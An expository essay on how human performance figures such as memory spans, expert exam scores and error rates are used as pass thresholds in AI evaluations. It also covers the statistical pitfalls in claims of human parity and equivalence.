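# Human parameter values as pass thresholds in AI evaluations

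## Human numbers as pass marks and the claims built on them

Many evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) use measurements of human performance as pass marks. A system passes if it matches, for example, the length of a list that adults can remember, the time they need to press a key, or the share of exam questions that specialists answer correctly. Evaluators use these numbers to judge how capable a system is, to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards, and sometimes to study how it works internally. Matching the human number can help with each of these, but only alongside further assumptions, which differ for each use.

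Digit span, the number of briefly presented digits a person can repeat in order, is a simple example. Adults average about seven. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave the task to large language models. They included seven-digit lists because that length matches human performance, and the models repeated both these and much longer lists almost without error.

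If an evaluator had stopped at seven and recorded a pass, they would have learned at least that this system returns seven digits in the right order when given these instructions. The pass would not establish that the system has a short-term memory. A person who repeats the list has to hold it in mind after the digits have gone, but for a language model the list normally stays in the text it processes while answering, so the task is closer to copying from a page. According to *CogBattery* (2026), a set of cognitive tests that compares models with people, digit-span scores obtained with the earlier text still visible "are not capacity estimates".

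### Parameter values, baselines, thresholds and triggers

A *human parameter value* is a quantity measured on people, such as a memory span of seven digits. In the flanker task, participants respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore its neighbours. De Langis and colleagues give typical human reaction times of 300 to 500 milliseconds, and accuracies of about 93% to 96% on the harder trials, where the neighbouring letters call for the opposite response. Psychologists collected these numbers to study people, and they become standards for machines only when somebody decides to use them that way.

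A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on a test, which evaluators compare with an AI system's score on the same test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert baseline of about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, which is the average score of specialists in the relevant field. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, instead proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. A newspaper could call a system "human-level" for matching either group.

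A *pass threshold* is the value at which a system passes an evaluation. Evaluators have to choose it, because human data alone do not determine it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to turn human numbers into thresholds. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and well developed as those of a well-educated adult, and divides that adult's cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of a total score. The speed section has ten small tasks, and a system earns one percentage point for each task it does at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. When transcribing clean speech, a system must get fewer than 5.83% of the words wrong, a figure the paper labels human-level. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which the taker works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes,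 a system earns nothing below the human median, half the points between the median and the 90th percentile, and all of them at or above the 90th percentile. Another evaluator could reasonably have chosen different cut-offs from the same distribution of human scores.

A *trigger* is a threshold that requires a decision when a system crosses it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Some triggers mention people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one that the company would consider met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost.

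These examples come from three settings. Capability evaluations aim to measure how much a system can do, and the human number marks a level of achievement. In safety frameworks, developers set out which capabilities would call for which protections, and the human number helps to set the trigger. In cognitive-science tests, researchers give a model an experiment designed for people to try to learn about the processes behind its answers. The same number can appear in all three settings. An evaluator who takes a memory span from a psychology experiment and uses it to score capability is asking a different question, even if the test is unchanged.

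### Why people are the reference

One reason for using human thresholds is that they are familiar. Romero and colleagues say comparisons with people matter for communicating risk because policymakers and the public have an intuition about what people can do. A reader who has never seen the test can still understand "as accurate as a specialist". But this intuition can mislead when applied to AI. People's abilities tend to go together, so somebody who does well on tests of abstract reasoning will probably do well on other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this correlation does not necessarily hold for AI systems, so they give reasoning no more weight than any other ability. A reader who hears that a machine reasons at the human median may still assume that its other abilities are near the median too.

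People are also the workers whom AI systems might replace. To judge whether a system can take over a task, an evaluator needs to know how well the people who now do it perform, and this would be true even if a better unit of intelligence existed. This seems the strongest of the reasons, but it is also the narrowest, because it justifies only a baseline drawn from the relevant workers doing the relevant work. It does not support a pass mark such as a memory span of seven digits, since employers don't pay people to recall digits.

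Human scores are also used as thresholds because there is no other natural unit. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), AI benchmarks (standardised sets of test items) differ from rulers and scales because they measure abstract concepts indirectly, and those concepts have no definite metric. A score of 86% on a reasoning test is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions are, and testing a group of people is one way to find out. For general intelligence, there are even fewer options for comparison, because humans are, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, "the only existing example".

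Romero and colleagues see nothing improper in building a scale on such a reference, arguing that units usually rest on consensus. The metre began as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and James Watt's horsepower made it possible to compare the power that very different machines require. Rating an engine in horsepower doesn't imply that it works like a horse, and a human unit for AI could likewise be used without implying that the system works like a person. But physicists can define power without mentioning horses, as work done per unit of time, and can check that a horse and an engine deliver the same thing. Reasoning and memory have no agreed definition of that kind, so the check is much harder.

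A human scale would also be useless for AI systems unless the items that people find hard were harder for the systems too. Romero and colleagues respond that the errors of people and AI systems do correlate, given a good measure of difficulty. They cite work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where success falls as the measured difficulty of the item rises. This is enough to make a human-based scale worth trying, but it leaves open whether a given point on the scale means the same for people and AI systems.

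### Five claims and what each one needs

In educational and psychological measurement, Michael Kane and Samuel Messick developed the view that a test is valid or invalid only for a proposed interpretation or use of its scores. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies this view to AI evaluation. Whether digit span is a good test for a language model therefore depends on what a pass is supposed to show. Passing a threshold set at a human value may be taken to support any of five claims: that the scores are comparable, that the system has the ability the test measures in people, that it can do the work, that a safeguard is needed, or that it works by the same mechanism as a person.

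*Comparable scores.* On the modest reading, a pass means that the machine did as well as people did. Even this requires that the people belong to the group the claim names, and that they and the system took the same test under conditions that favoured neither. Digit span scores are hard to compare on these terms because the human participants lose sight of the list. Response times are also hard to compare because they depend partly on hardware and network connections, as Burnell and colleagues note, and an operator could turn a fail into a pass by renting faster chips. To judge whether scores are comparable, a reader needs to know how the evaluators obtained the human number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, therefore asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developers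 recruited them and what resources they could use. Practice has often been looser, and reviewers of published baselines have found small convenience samples and test items that differed between people and models.

An evaluator may conclude from a score comparable to a human's that the system has a working memory, can reason, or understands what other people believe. This assumes that the test measures the same thing in the system as in people, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the error to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it had died. Test designers choose and calibrate their questions using the answers of a particular human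 population, so they have established the link between score and ability only for that population.

Hendrycks and colleagues do make the ability claim. They use human test batteries to find out whether AI systems have the specific abilities that people have, and they take precautions on some tests. An accuracy of 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a test of logical reasoning, earns the points on deduction only if the system also passes checks for memorised answers and for robustness. An accuracy of 87.5% on FANToM, a test of reasoning about what others know, is necessary but not sufficient for the relevant points. These precautions address the possibility that the system has seen the answers and, in part, the possibility that its score depends on a particular wording. They do not show that the remaining success reflects the human ability.

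The claim that a system can do a professional's job because it equals the professional on a test rests on the premise that test performance predicts job performance. The job also involves particular materials, tools and supervision, and the prediction has to hold under those conditions. Few designers of cognitive batteries would accept this premise without more evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues insist that anyone deploying a system in a particular setting must evaluate it on the workflows of that setting. Reynolds gives an example of a claim made without such an evaluation. Vendors of legal-research software advertised their products as free of hallucinations, or invented statements, because of how they had built them. Researchers later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors relied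 on a design rather than a test score, but they too had not established that it predicted performance on the job.

Using a human score to trigger a safeguard assumes that the expected harm becomes large enough at that score to justify the safeguard. Facts about human performance can't establish this. A system that falls well short of an expert might still give dangerous help to a novice, in which case an expert-level threshold comes too late. In a field where experts can do little damage, the same threshold may come too early. The assumption rests on a forecast of misuse and accidents and a judgement about how much risk to accept, so two evaluators could agree on every score and still disagree about the trigger.

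A human-sized number is evidence that a machine works the way people do only if a system with a different mechanism would have been unlikely to produce it. Repeating seven digits correctly fails this requirement, since any program that copies text can do it. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two terms that journalists and researchers tend to confuse. A system is *human-level* if its accuracy matches or exceeds that of people, and *human-like* if it resembles them in its errors and uncertainty, even if it is less accurate. Even human-like behaviour does not establish how a system works internally. Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could give human-like answers without any genuine cognitive processing. Burnell and colleagues designed their framework to describe what a system accomplishes, and they take no position on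 how it does so.

The five claims do not build on one another in sequence. An employer can establish that a system does the work by trying it on the work, however it scores on tests of memory or reasoning. A model that helped somebody build a weapon would call for safeguards even if its methods were nothing like a human's. And a system that makes human-like errors might share something with human cognition even if its accuracy falls below the human baseline.

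Where an evaluator does want to go from one claim to another, support for the separate steps may not add up. Reynolds writes the point as a formula:

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences, $\mathrm{Warr}$ means that the evidence for an inference is sufficient for the intended use, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the inference that makes the first step and then the second. Suppose one study finds that a language model answers legal questions about supplied texts as well as lawyers do, and another, by a law firm, finds that the firm's memos contain few errors when they are drafted with an AI product and checked by staff. Both studies may be sound. But the second examined a product combined with a search tool and human reviewers, and its result might have been the same with a weaker model and more attentive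 reviewers. The firm has good evidence about its memos, but none of that evidence comes from the model's match with lawyers on the test.

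## Whose number the human baseline is, and how it is measured

An evaluator needs a score for people before claiming that a system scores as well as they do. That score is an estimate that depends on who took the test and under what conditions. Another group, or the same group with more time, would have scored differently. Two evaluators using different human scores can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system, even if both calculate correctly.

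Most benchmarks have no human score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Existing human baselines are often poor. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to develop a framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They turned it into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although researchers often use them to call a model "super-human". Romero and colleagues, who draw on this review, also list missing uncertainty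 estimates among the common faults.

### Who took the test

"Human" scores come from very different groups. Romero and colleagues collected human results from several public sources. PISA, an international school survey, tests 15-year-olds. The UK Biobank study recruited British adults aged 40 to 69. In a large sample for ICAR, a set of public-domain reasoning tests, the average age was 26 and about three-quarters of the participants lived in the United States. Any of these groups can supply a legitimate human success rate, but a system that matches one may not match the others.

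On specialised tests, the human baseline also depends on expertise. GPQA Diamond, for instance, draws its science questions from a larger collection called GPQA. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of the GPQA questions correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite spending over half an hour on average with unrestricted web access.

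Experts also differ from one another. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reasoning, reports results for eight chemists, who averaged 73.3%. One of them scored 94.1% on questions from his own area. A model that scored 85% both overall and in that area would beat the chemists' average but not that chemist's score. For this reason, the *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard calls for developers who report an "expert" baseline to name the experts' specific fields. For full credit, they must also disclose anything about recruitment that could bias the sample, such as drawing all the experts from one research group.

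For GPQA Diamond, the choice of experts was enough to change a verdict. The benchmark's creators kept 198 questions that expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had not. At least three expert scores are cited for the set. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a list of tests from a company that compares models, gives 65%, but that is the experts' score on the larger collection. LabIndex, an unofficial index of benchmarks, gives 81.3% for the expert checkers on the Diamond questions. OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs, who scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

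The checkers' 81.3% is probably too high, because the creators tended to keep questions that the checkers had answered correctly, including by lucky guesses. The checkers therefore score higher on the selected set than they would on fresh questions of equal difficulty. (They would have scored 100% if the creators had applied this rule without exception.) OpenAI's experts had no such advantage, so their score seems the better guide to how a new specialist would do.

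OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* describes o1, which scored 78%, as the first model to surpass human experts on this benchmark. The model would not have passed if the checkers' score had been the baseline. The choice of baseline makes no difference for later models such as GPT-5.2, which scored 92% by OpenAI's account.

### Effort, time and tools

People do worse when they have little reason to try. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where physicians answer medical questions and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, downloaded the answers and found that the physicians' averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211, and that some of the physicians' replies were a single curt sentence.

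This is a weak baseline for the claim that ChatGPT gives better medical advice than doctors, because a doctor in a consultation would normally say more, but it is a reasonable one for someone who has no doctor and would otherwise ask the forum. Collins adds, in AI's favour, that people who discuss whether AI should replace human judgement often imagine an ideal physician with an excellent bedside manner, while actual physicians vary.

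In a formal test, evaluators can influence how hard participants try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to report how much time participants had. For full credit, they must also describe how they motivated participants and how long a typical question took. The standard's example text describes experts who earn $200 an hour, with bonuses for scores above 60%, 70% and 80%. They may use the internet but not AI assistants. The standard warns that a poorly motivated group produces an artificially low baseline, which could lead readers to overstate a model's risk. In an ordinary capability evaluation, the same low baseline would make the model look more impressive than it is.

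The rule against AI assistants is harder to justify for work that professionals now routinely do with them. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) allowed human participants to use an assistant in *AppSci-Bench*. *AppSci-Bench* tests whether a language model can build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. The builder has to interview a simulated customer, explore the company's data and submit a working agent. For the human baseline, two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared them with an automated builder that also ran on Opus 4.8.

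The human number here is therefore the score of a person and a model together. A tie with the automated builder would suggest that the person added little. It would not show that Opus 4.8 equals an unaided programmer, who might have scored much lower in four hours. An employer whose staff already use such assistants would want this baseline because it reflects how they work. The people did contribute in at least one respect, since they drew 83% of the relevant requirements out of the simulated customer, while Opus 4.8 alone got 59%.

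### Which questions, and who judges the answers

Testing people is expensive, so evaluators often give them a shorter or different test. The eight chemists in *ChemExplain* answered a 600-question subset while the models answered the full benchmark, and the paper avoids comparing the two sets of results directly. Anyone who has the models' answers can easily fix this by scoring them on the same 600 questions.

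In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports that developers had published alongside new models in spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

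Reed and colleagues point out that one of the added scores did not compare Gemini with human experts on equal terms. It came from the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about solving problems in laboratory protocols. The experts had to identify every correct option, whereas Gemini had to pick a single correct one. Results for two OpenAI models suggest how much this matters. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% when they had to pick one option. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, though the two versions also differed slightly in their questions. The experts would presumably have done better on the easier format too, so the comparison favours Gemini.

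For open-ended work such as translation, the human score also depends on the judges. In 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. The team meant that bilingual judges did not rate the machine's translations significantly differently from human ones. The judges rated sentences one at a time.

Later that year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the translations again. When these judges saw whole documents, they preferred the human versions. Whole documents reveal errors that single sentences hide, such as a company's name changing from one sentence to the next. Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which tend to be simpler and easier to translate. On sentences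 originally written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher. These re-evaluations used the same human translations as the original study, but changed who judged them, how much text the judges saw and which sentences were included.

### The average, the majority or the best person

Once the answers are in, evaluators still have to reduce them to one number. The average describes a typical participant. A majority vote, which counts an answer as correct if most participants gave it, usually produces a higher figure. Suppose three experts each answer 70% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

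$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If three experts each answer 70% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, their majority vote is correct 78% of the time. With nine such experts, the figure is about 90%. Real experts tend to miss the same hard questions, so the actual gain is smaller, but a system that beats the average expert may still score below a small panel's majority vote.

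Evaluators can also report the best individual score. The best of the eight chemists scored 80.0%, nearly seven points above the average. The best score tends to rise with the size of the group, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional or lucky.

A reader can try several of these choices on the results from Srivastava and colleagues. The agent's score for each task is the average of three successful attempts, and all scores run from 0 to 1.

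| Task | Weaker person | Stronger person | Average of the two | Automated builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice review | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Customer records | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Banking service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

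The automated builder wins four of the seven tasks against the weaker person, three against the average, and only one, making slides, against the stronger person. Depending on the baseline, one could truthfully report that the AI beat a human on most tasks or that a human beat the AI on nearly all of them.

### How precise the number is

Even with the group, the conditions and the summary settled, the evaluators have tested only some of the people they want to describe. Suppose ten experts take a test and average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If they are a random sample of the relevant experts, a 95% confidence interval for the average of all such experts is:

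$$70 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 70 \pm 7.2$$

The factor 2.26 comes from the t-distribution and allows for the small sample. The interval runs from about 63% to 77%, so if a system scores 67%, the evaluators cannot say whether it is above or below "expert level". To say that it is equal to the experts, they would need a different kind of test, such as a non-inferiority test of whether the system is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

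Adding participants narrows the interval slowly, and the evaluators would need about a hundred experts to bring it to two points either side. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends a power calculation, which estimates before the study how many participants it would take to detect a difference of a given size. With two participants and the same standard deviation, the formula above gives an interval of about 90 points either side, which is too wide to be informative. Srivastava and colleagues sensibly treat each of their human attempts as a single point of comparison.

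The interval shows the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of individual experts' scores. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, about one expert in six would score above 80%. A system at 80% would then be clearly better than the average expert but still worse than many individual experts. The interval also can't correct for a biased sample. If all ten experts came from one strong laboratory, adding a hundred more from the same laboratory would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

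The best-known human baseline measured on too few people is the one for ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program has to name the main object in a photograph. In 2015 Olga Russakovsky and colleagues published a human error rate of 5.1%, counting an error when the correct label was not among five guesses. That figure came from one annotator, who had practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second, less practised annotator labelled 258 images and made errors on 12%. The same year, a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% for its system and described this as surpassing human-level performance.

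The difference between 4.94% and 5.1% is smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of images alone. With 1,500 images, a 95% interval around 5.1% runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The two annotators differ by even more. The winning system of 2014, with an error rate of 6.7%, would already have been far ahead of the second annotator. The date on which machines overtook people at this task therefore depends on which annotator is used as the baseline. Image classifiers have since improved so much that the question has only historical interest, but baselines of one or two people are still common enough to cause the same problem in other evaluations.

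### A scale anchored to the world's population

Romero and colleagues propose a more general solution, which is to replace these assorted groups with the population of the whole world. Each question gets a difficulty level $L$:

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person would answer correctly, and $B$ is the base of the scale. A question that everyone can answer has level 0. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has level 2. Saying that a system can handle questions up to level 2 means the same thing whichever test the questions came from. Evaluators could also introduce a harder test without recruiting new people to take it.

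In practice the base has to differ between abilities. Romero and colleagues started from existing rubrics that a language model uses to grade each question from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention or knowledge. They then estimated how quickly the share of people who succeed falls as the grade rises. The bases run from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes a competent person. Taken literally, a base of 32 means that about 3% of people succeed at level 1 and 0.1% at level 2. With a base of 1.6, the value for comprehension, the shares are 63% and 39%. The original rubrics assumed a base of 10 throughout, so equal grades on different abilities could represent very different shares of humanity. Some of the new estimates are unreliable. Among questions about other people's minds, for example, the supposedly harder ones came out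 as easier, probably because there were few examples.

Because the world population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, a system can reach its average more easily than that of educated, healthy adults. The authors acknowledge this oddity but reply that the world population is used only to set the scale's unit. Once the scale exists, anyone can place a narrower group on it, such as university students, and compare a system with them.

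A more serious difficulty is that nobody has given these tests to a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues therefore use language models to estimate the worldwide success rate. They give a model the question, a description of the people who took the test, and those people's success rate. For instance, 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA solved a problem about walking speed. The model has to adjust that figure for adults who have forgotten their school mathematics, people who had little schooling, and other differences.

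To test whether models can do this, the authors gave them the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which was already known. On the ICAR reasoning tests, the five models' estimates correlated with the true rates at between 0.92 and 0.98. They were off by three or four percentage points on average, compared with about seven when the subgroup's own rate was used as the estimate.

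On TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, the correlations were only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' own rates, with no model involved, correlated with the full results at about 0.83. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second is an average over countries, but they suggest that the models' adjustments did more harm than good on this test. The correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

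Romero and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the method's errors grow predictably with cultural distance from the models' training data, and they expect better models to narrow the gap. They may be right, and a predictable error is easier to correct than a random one. But a scale meant to represent the whole world has to work in Egypt and Indonesia, and the extrapolation currently seems least reliable where it is most needed. The check was also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample the model had to predict, and the children in TIMSS were all at school, whereas the world estimate has to cover adults who never attended school.

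The models' estimates for the world population can't be checked against true values, but they can be compared with one another. When the models estimated worldwide success rates for TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' actual rates by 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. Some difference is expected because the pupils don't represent the world's population, but the estimates vary so much between models that the position of "human level" on the scale would depend heavily on which model supplied them.

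## Pass thresholds as floors, targets and tests of equivalence

Evaluators who have a human score must still decide which results count as a pass. They might require a system to reach the score, to be close to it, or to fall no more than a few points short. The same result can pass under one rule and fail under another, and a pass supports a different claim under each rule.

### Floors and targets

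A *floor* is a threshold that a system passes by matching or exceeding the human number. A *target* is a threshold that it passes only by scoring close to that number, so a score far above it fails. For example, a language model that can repeat lists of up to 50 digits passes a floor of seven digits but fails a target of seven, even if the evaluator allows two digits either side.

A floor is enough for a user who only needs digits repeated, because extra capacity is no drawback. Evidence that the model's memory resembles a person's requires a target, which excludes programs that copy text of any length. But a program whose designer has capped it at seven digits would also hit the target, so hitting it is only a first step in showing human likeness.

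Most human thresholds in AI evaluation are floors, even when the test comes from an experiment better suited to a target. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they slow down when the word names a different colour. Psychologists study this delay because it suggests that people can't help reading the word. Hendrycks and colleagues use the task to test how fast a system can name things, and require a delay of less than 90 milliseconds. A system with no delay passes, although a person with no delay would be very unusual. A pass is therefore no evidence that the system processes words and colours as people do, though this may be a reasonable way to score naming.

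Some scoring rules neither reward nor penalise a system for doing better than the human baseline. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that players must work out for themselves, compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline and caps the score for each level at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, because of this cap, players could beat the baseline by a wide margin on most levels, do slightly worse on one, and finish below 100%. The baseline was previously the second-best human result, which sometimes reflected a lucky early choice, and ARC Prize has since made it less sensitive to such outliers. The cap is suitable for testing whether a system is at least as efficient as people on every level, but not for measuring overall efficiency.

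### A percentile of people or the needs of a job

Test designers call a cut-off *norm-referenced* if it is a position among test-takers, such as the 90th percentile for a university that admits the top tenth of applicants. They call it *criterion-referenced* if it is based on what a task requires, as in a driving test, which everybody or nobody might pass on a given day.

A pass threshold set at the human level can be too lenient for some uses and stricter than necessary for others. Hendrycks and colleagues use a human-level error rate of 5.83% for transcription, or about one word in 17. At that rate, a 200-word note dictated by a doctor would contain about 12 wrong words, and the note could be dangerous if one of them was a dose. A journalist searching hours of interviews for a topic could tolerate twice as many errors.

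Norm-referenced cut-offs also move when human performance changes. Average performance on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, and publishers recalibrated the tests to keep the average score at 100. A system that gave the same answers throughout could have gone from above average to below average.

Boards that license professionals often set criterion-referenced pass marks with the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff. A panel of practitioners estimates the probability that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly, and the sum of these estimates is the pass mark. If the estimates for three questions are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, the pass mark is 2.25 out of 3. The panel can assume that candidates have had years of supervised practice, which the exam doesn't test. An AI system that reaches the same mark may have had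 no equivalent practice, so even a criterion-referenced threshold may need adjusting for AI systems.

Another approach is to compare a system's strengths with the demands of the work. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the capabilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates, but all the systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. Semantic memory (knowledge of facts), language and social cognition were among their strongest dimensions, while planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) were among the weakest. A system with a high overall estimate may therefore be poorly suited to a role that involves a lot of planning.

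### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A statistical test that finds no significant difference between a system and people does not show that they match, because a study can be too small to detect a difference. Evaluators often claim a match on this basis. The Microsoft team that announced "human parity" in translation in 2018 defined parity in this way.

Suppose people answer 80% of questions correctly and a model answers 78%, each on 200 independent questions. The standard error of the difference is:

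$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{200}} \approx 0.041$$

The model therefore scores about two points below people, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −10 to +6 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes −10, and a model ten points worse than people is not equivalent to them for most purposes.

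The inference is even weaker with fewer questions. If people scored 80% and the model 60% on 20 questions each, the interval for the difference would run from about −48 to +8 percentage points, and the evaluator could still report no significant difference. An evaluator who treats that result as parity could therefore make a finding of parity more likely by running a smaller study.

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first fixes a margin, which is the largest shortfall that would be acceptable. The test then starts from the assumption that the model falls short by at least that much, and the model passes only if the data rule this out. In the example with 200 questions, the one-sided 95% lower bound is:

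$$-2 - 1.645 \times 4.07 \approx -8.7$$

The model could plausibly be 8.7 points worse than people, so it fails with a margin of five points and passes with a margin of ten. If the scores stayed the same, it would need about 1,000 questions on each side to pass with the five-point margin. (This calculation allows only for the choice of questions. Variation between the people who took the test would widen the interval further.)

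The result depends heavily on the margin, which evaluators can't derive from statistics. In drug trials, researchers may accept a slightly less effective drug if it has fewer side effects, but they keep the margin well below the older drug's advantage over a placebo. An AI evaluator has to make a similar judgement about how much harm a few more errors would do, and has to make it before seeing the results, because someone who has already calculated a bound of −8.7 can easily justify a margin of nine. Each new model also has to be compared with people. If it only needs to come within five points of the previous model, the third model could be 15 points below the human baseline even though every model passed.

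A non-inferiority test is appropriate for a floor, and it allows the model to fall below the floor by up to a set margin. A target needs an *equivalence test*, which requires the model's score to be within the margin of the human score in either direction. A model that scored 95% on the 200 questions would easily pass the non-inferiority test but fail the equivalence test, just as a span of 50 meets a floor of seven but misses a target of seven.

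### The cut-offs in *A Definition of AGI*

Almost all the thresholds in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI are floors. The table lists one cut-off for each of the ten abilities and the percentage points, out of ten, that GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored on each.

| Ability | Example of a cut-off | Stated link to people | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Over 85% on PIQA (physical common sense) | None | 8 | 9 |
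| Reading and writing | 4 out of 6 on GRE essays | Graduate admissions exam | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Over 95% on GSM8K (school word problems) | None | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 86% on LogiQA 2.0 | "Human-level" | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 85% on dual 2-back | None | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 90% recall of a word list after 48 hours' worth of experience | None | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Under 5% invented answers on SimpleQA | None | 4 | 4 |
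| Visual processing | Over 80% on ClockBench (reading clocks) | None | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Under 5.83% word errors on clean speech | "Human-level" | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | As fast as the average educated adult | Direct comparison | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **27** | **57** |

In dual 2-back, the test-taker follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds at once and reports whenever an item matches the one two steps earlier in the same stream.

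Only five cut-offs are labelled "human-level": 86% on LogiQA 2.0; 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench, which both test reasoning about other people's minds; and word error rates of 5.83% on clean speech and 12.69% on noisier speech. A few others depend on human performance more directly. The scores on Raven's matrices are percentiles, and tasks such as listing uses for a pencil in one minute require the output of a typical educated adult. In several school subjects, a system can earn points with a 5 on an Advanced Placement exam, which often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher.

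Most of the remaining cut-offs are round numbers with no stated human source. Five visual reasoning tests, which cover skills as different as reading charts and mentally folding paper, all have a cut-off of 80%. Educated adults are very unlikely to score 80% on every one of them. Some round numbers may approximate human results. The cut-off on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, is 55%, and its creators reported that human experts scored 53.7% with 15 minutes per question. The requirement of fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the sorting rule changes without warning, could also come from human norms, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't say so.

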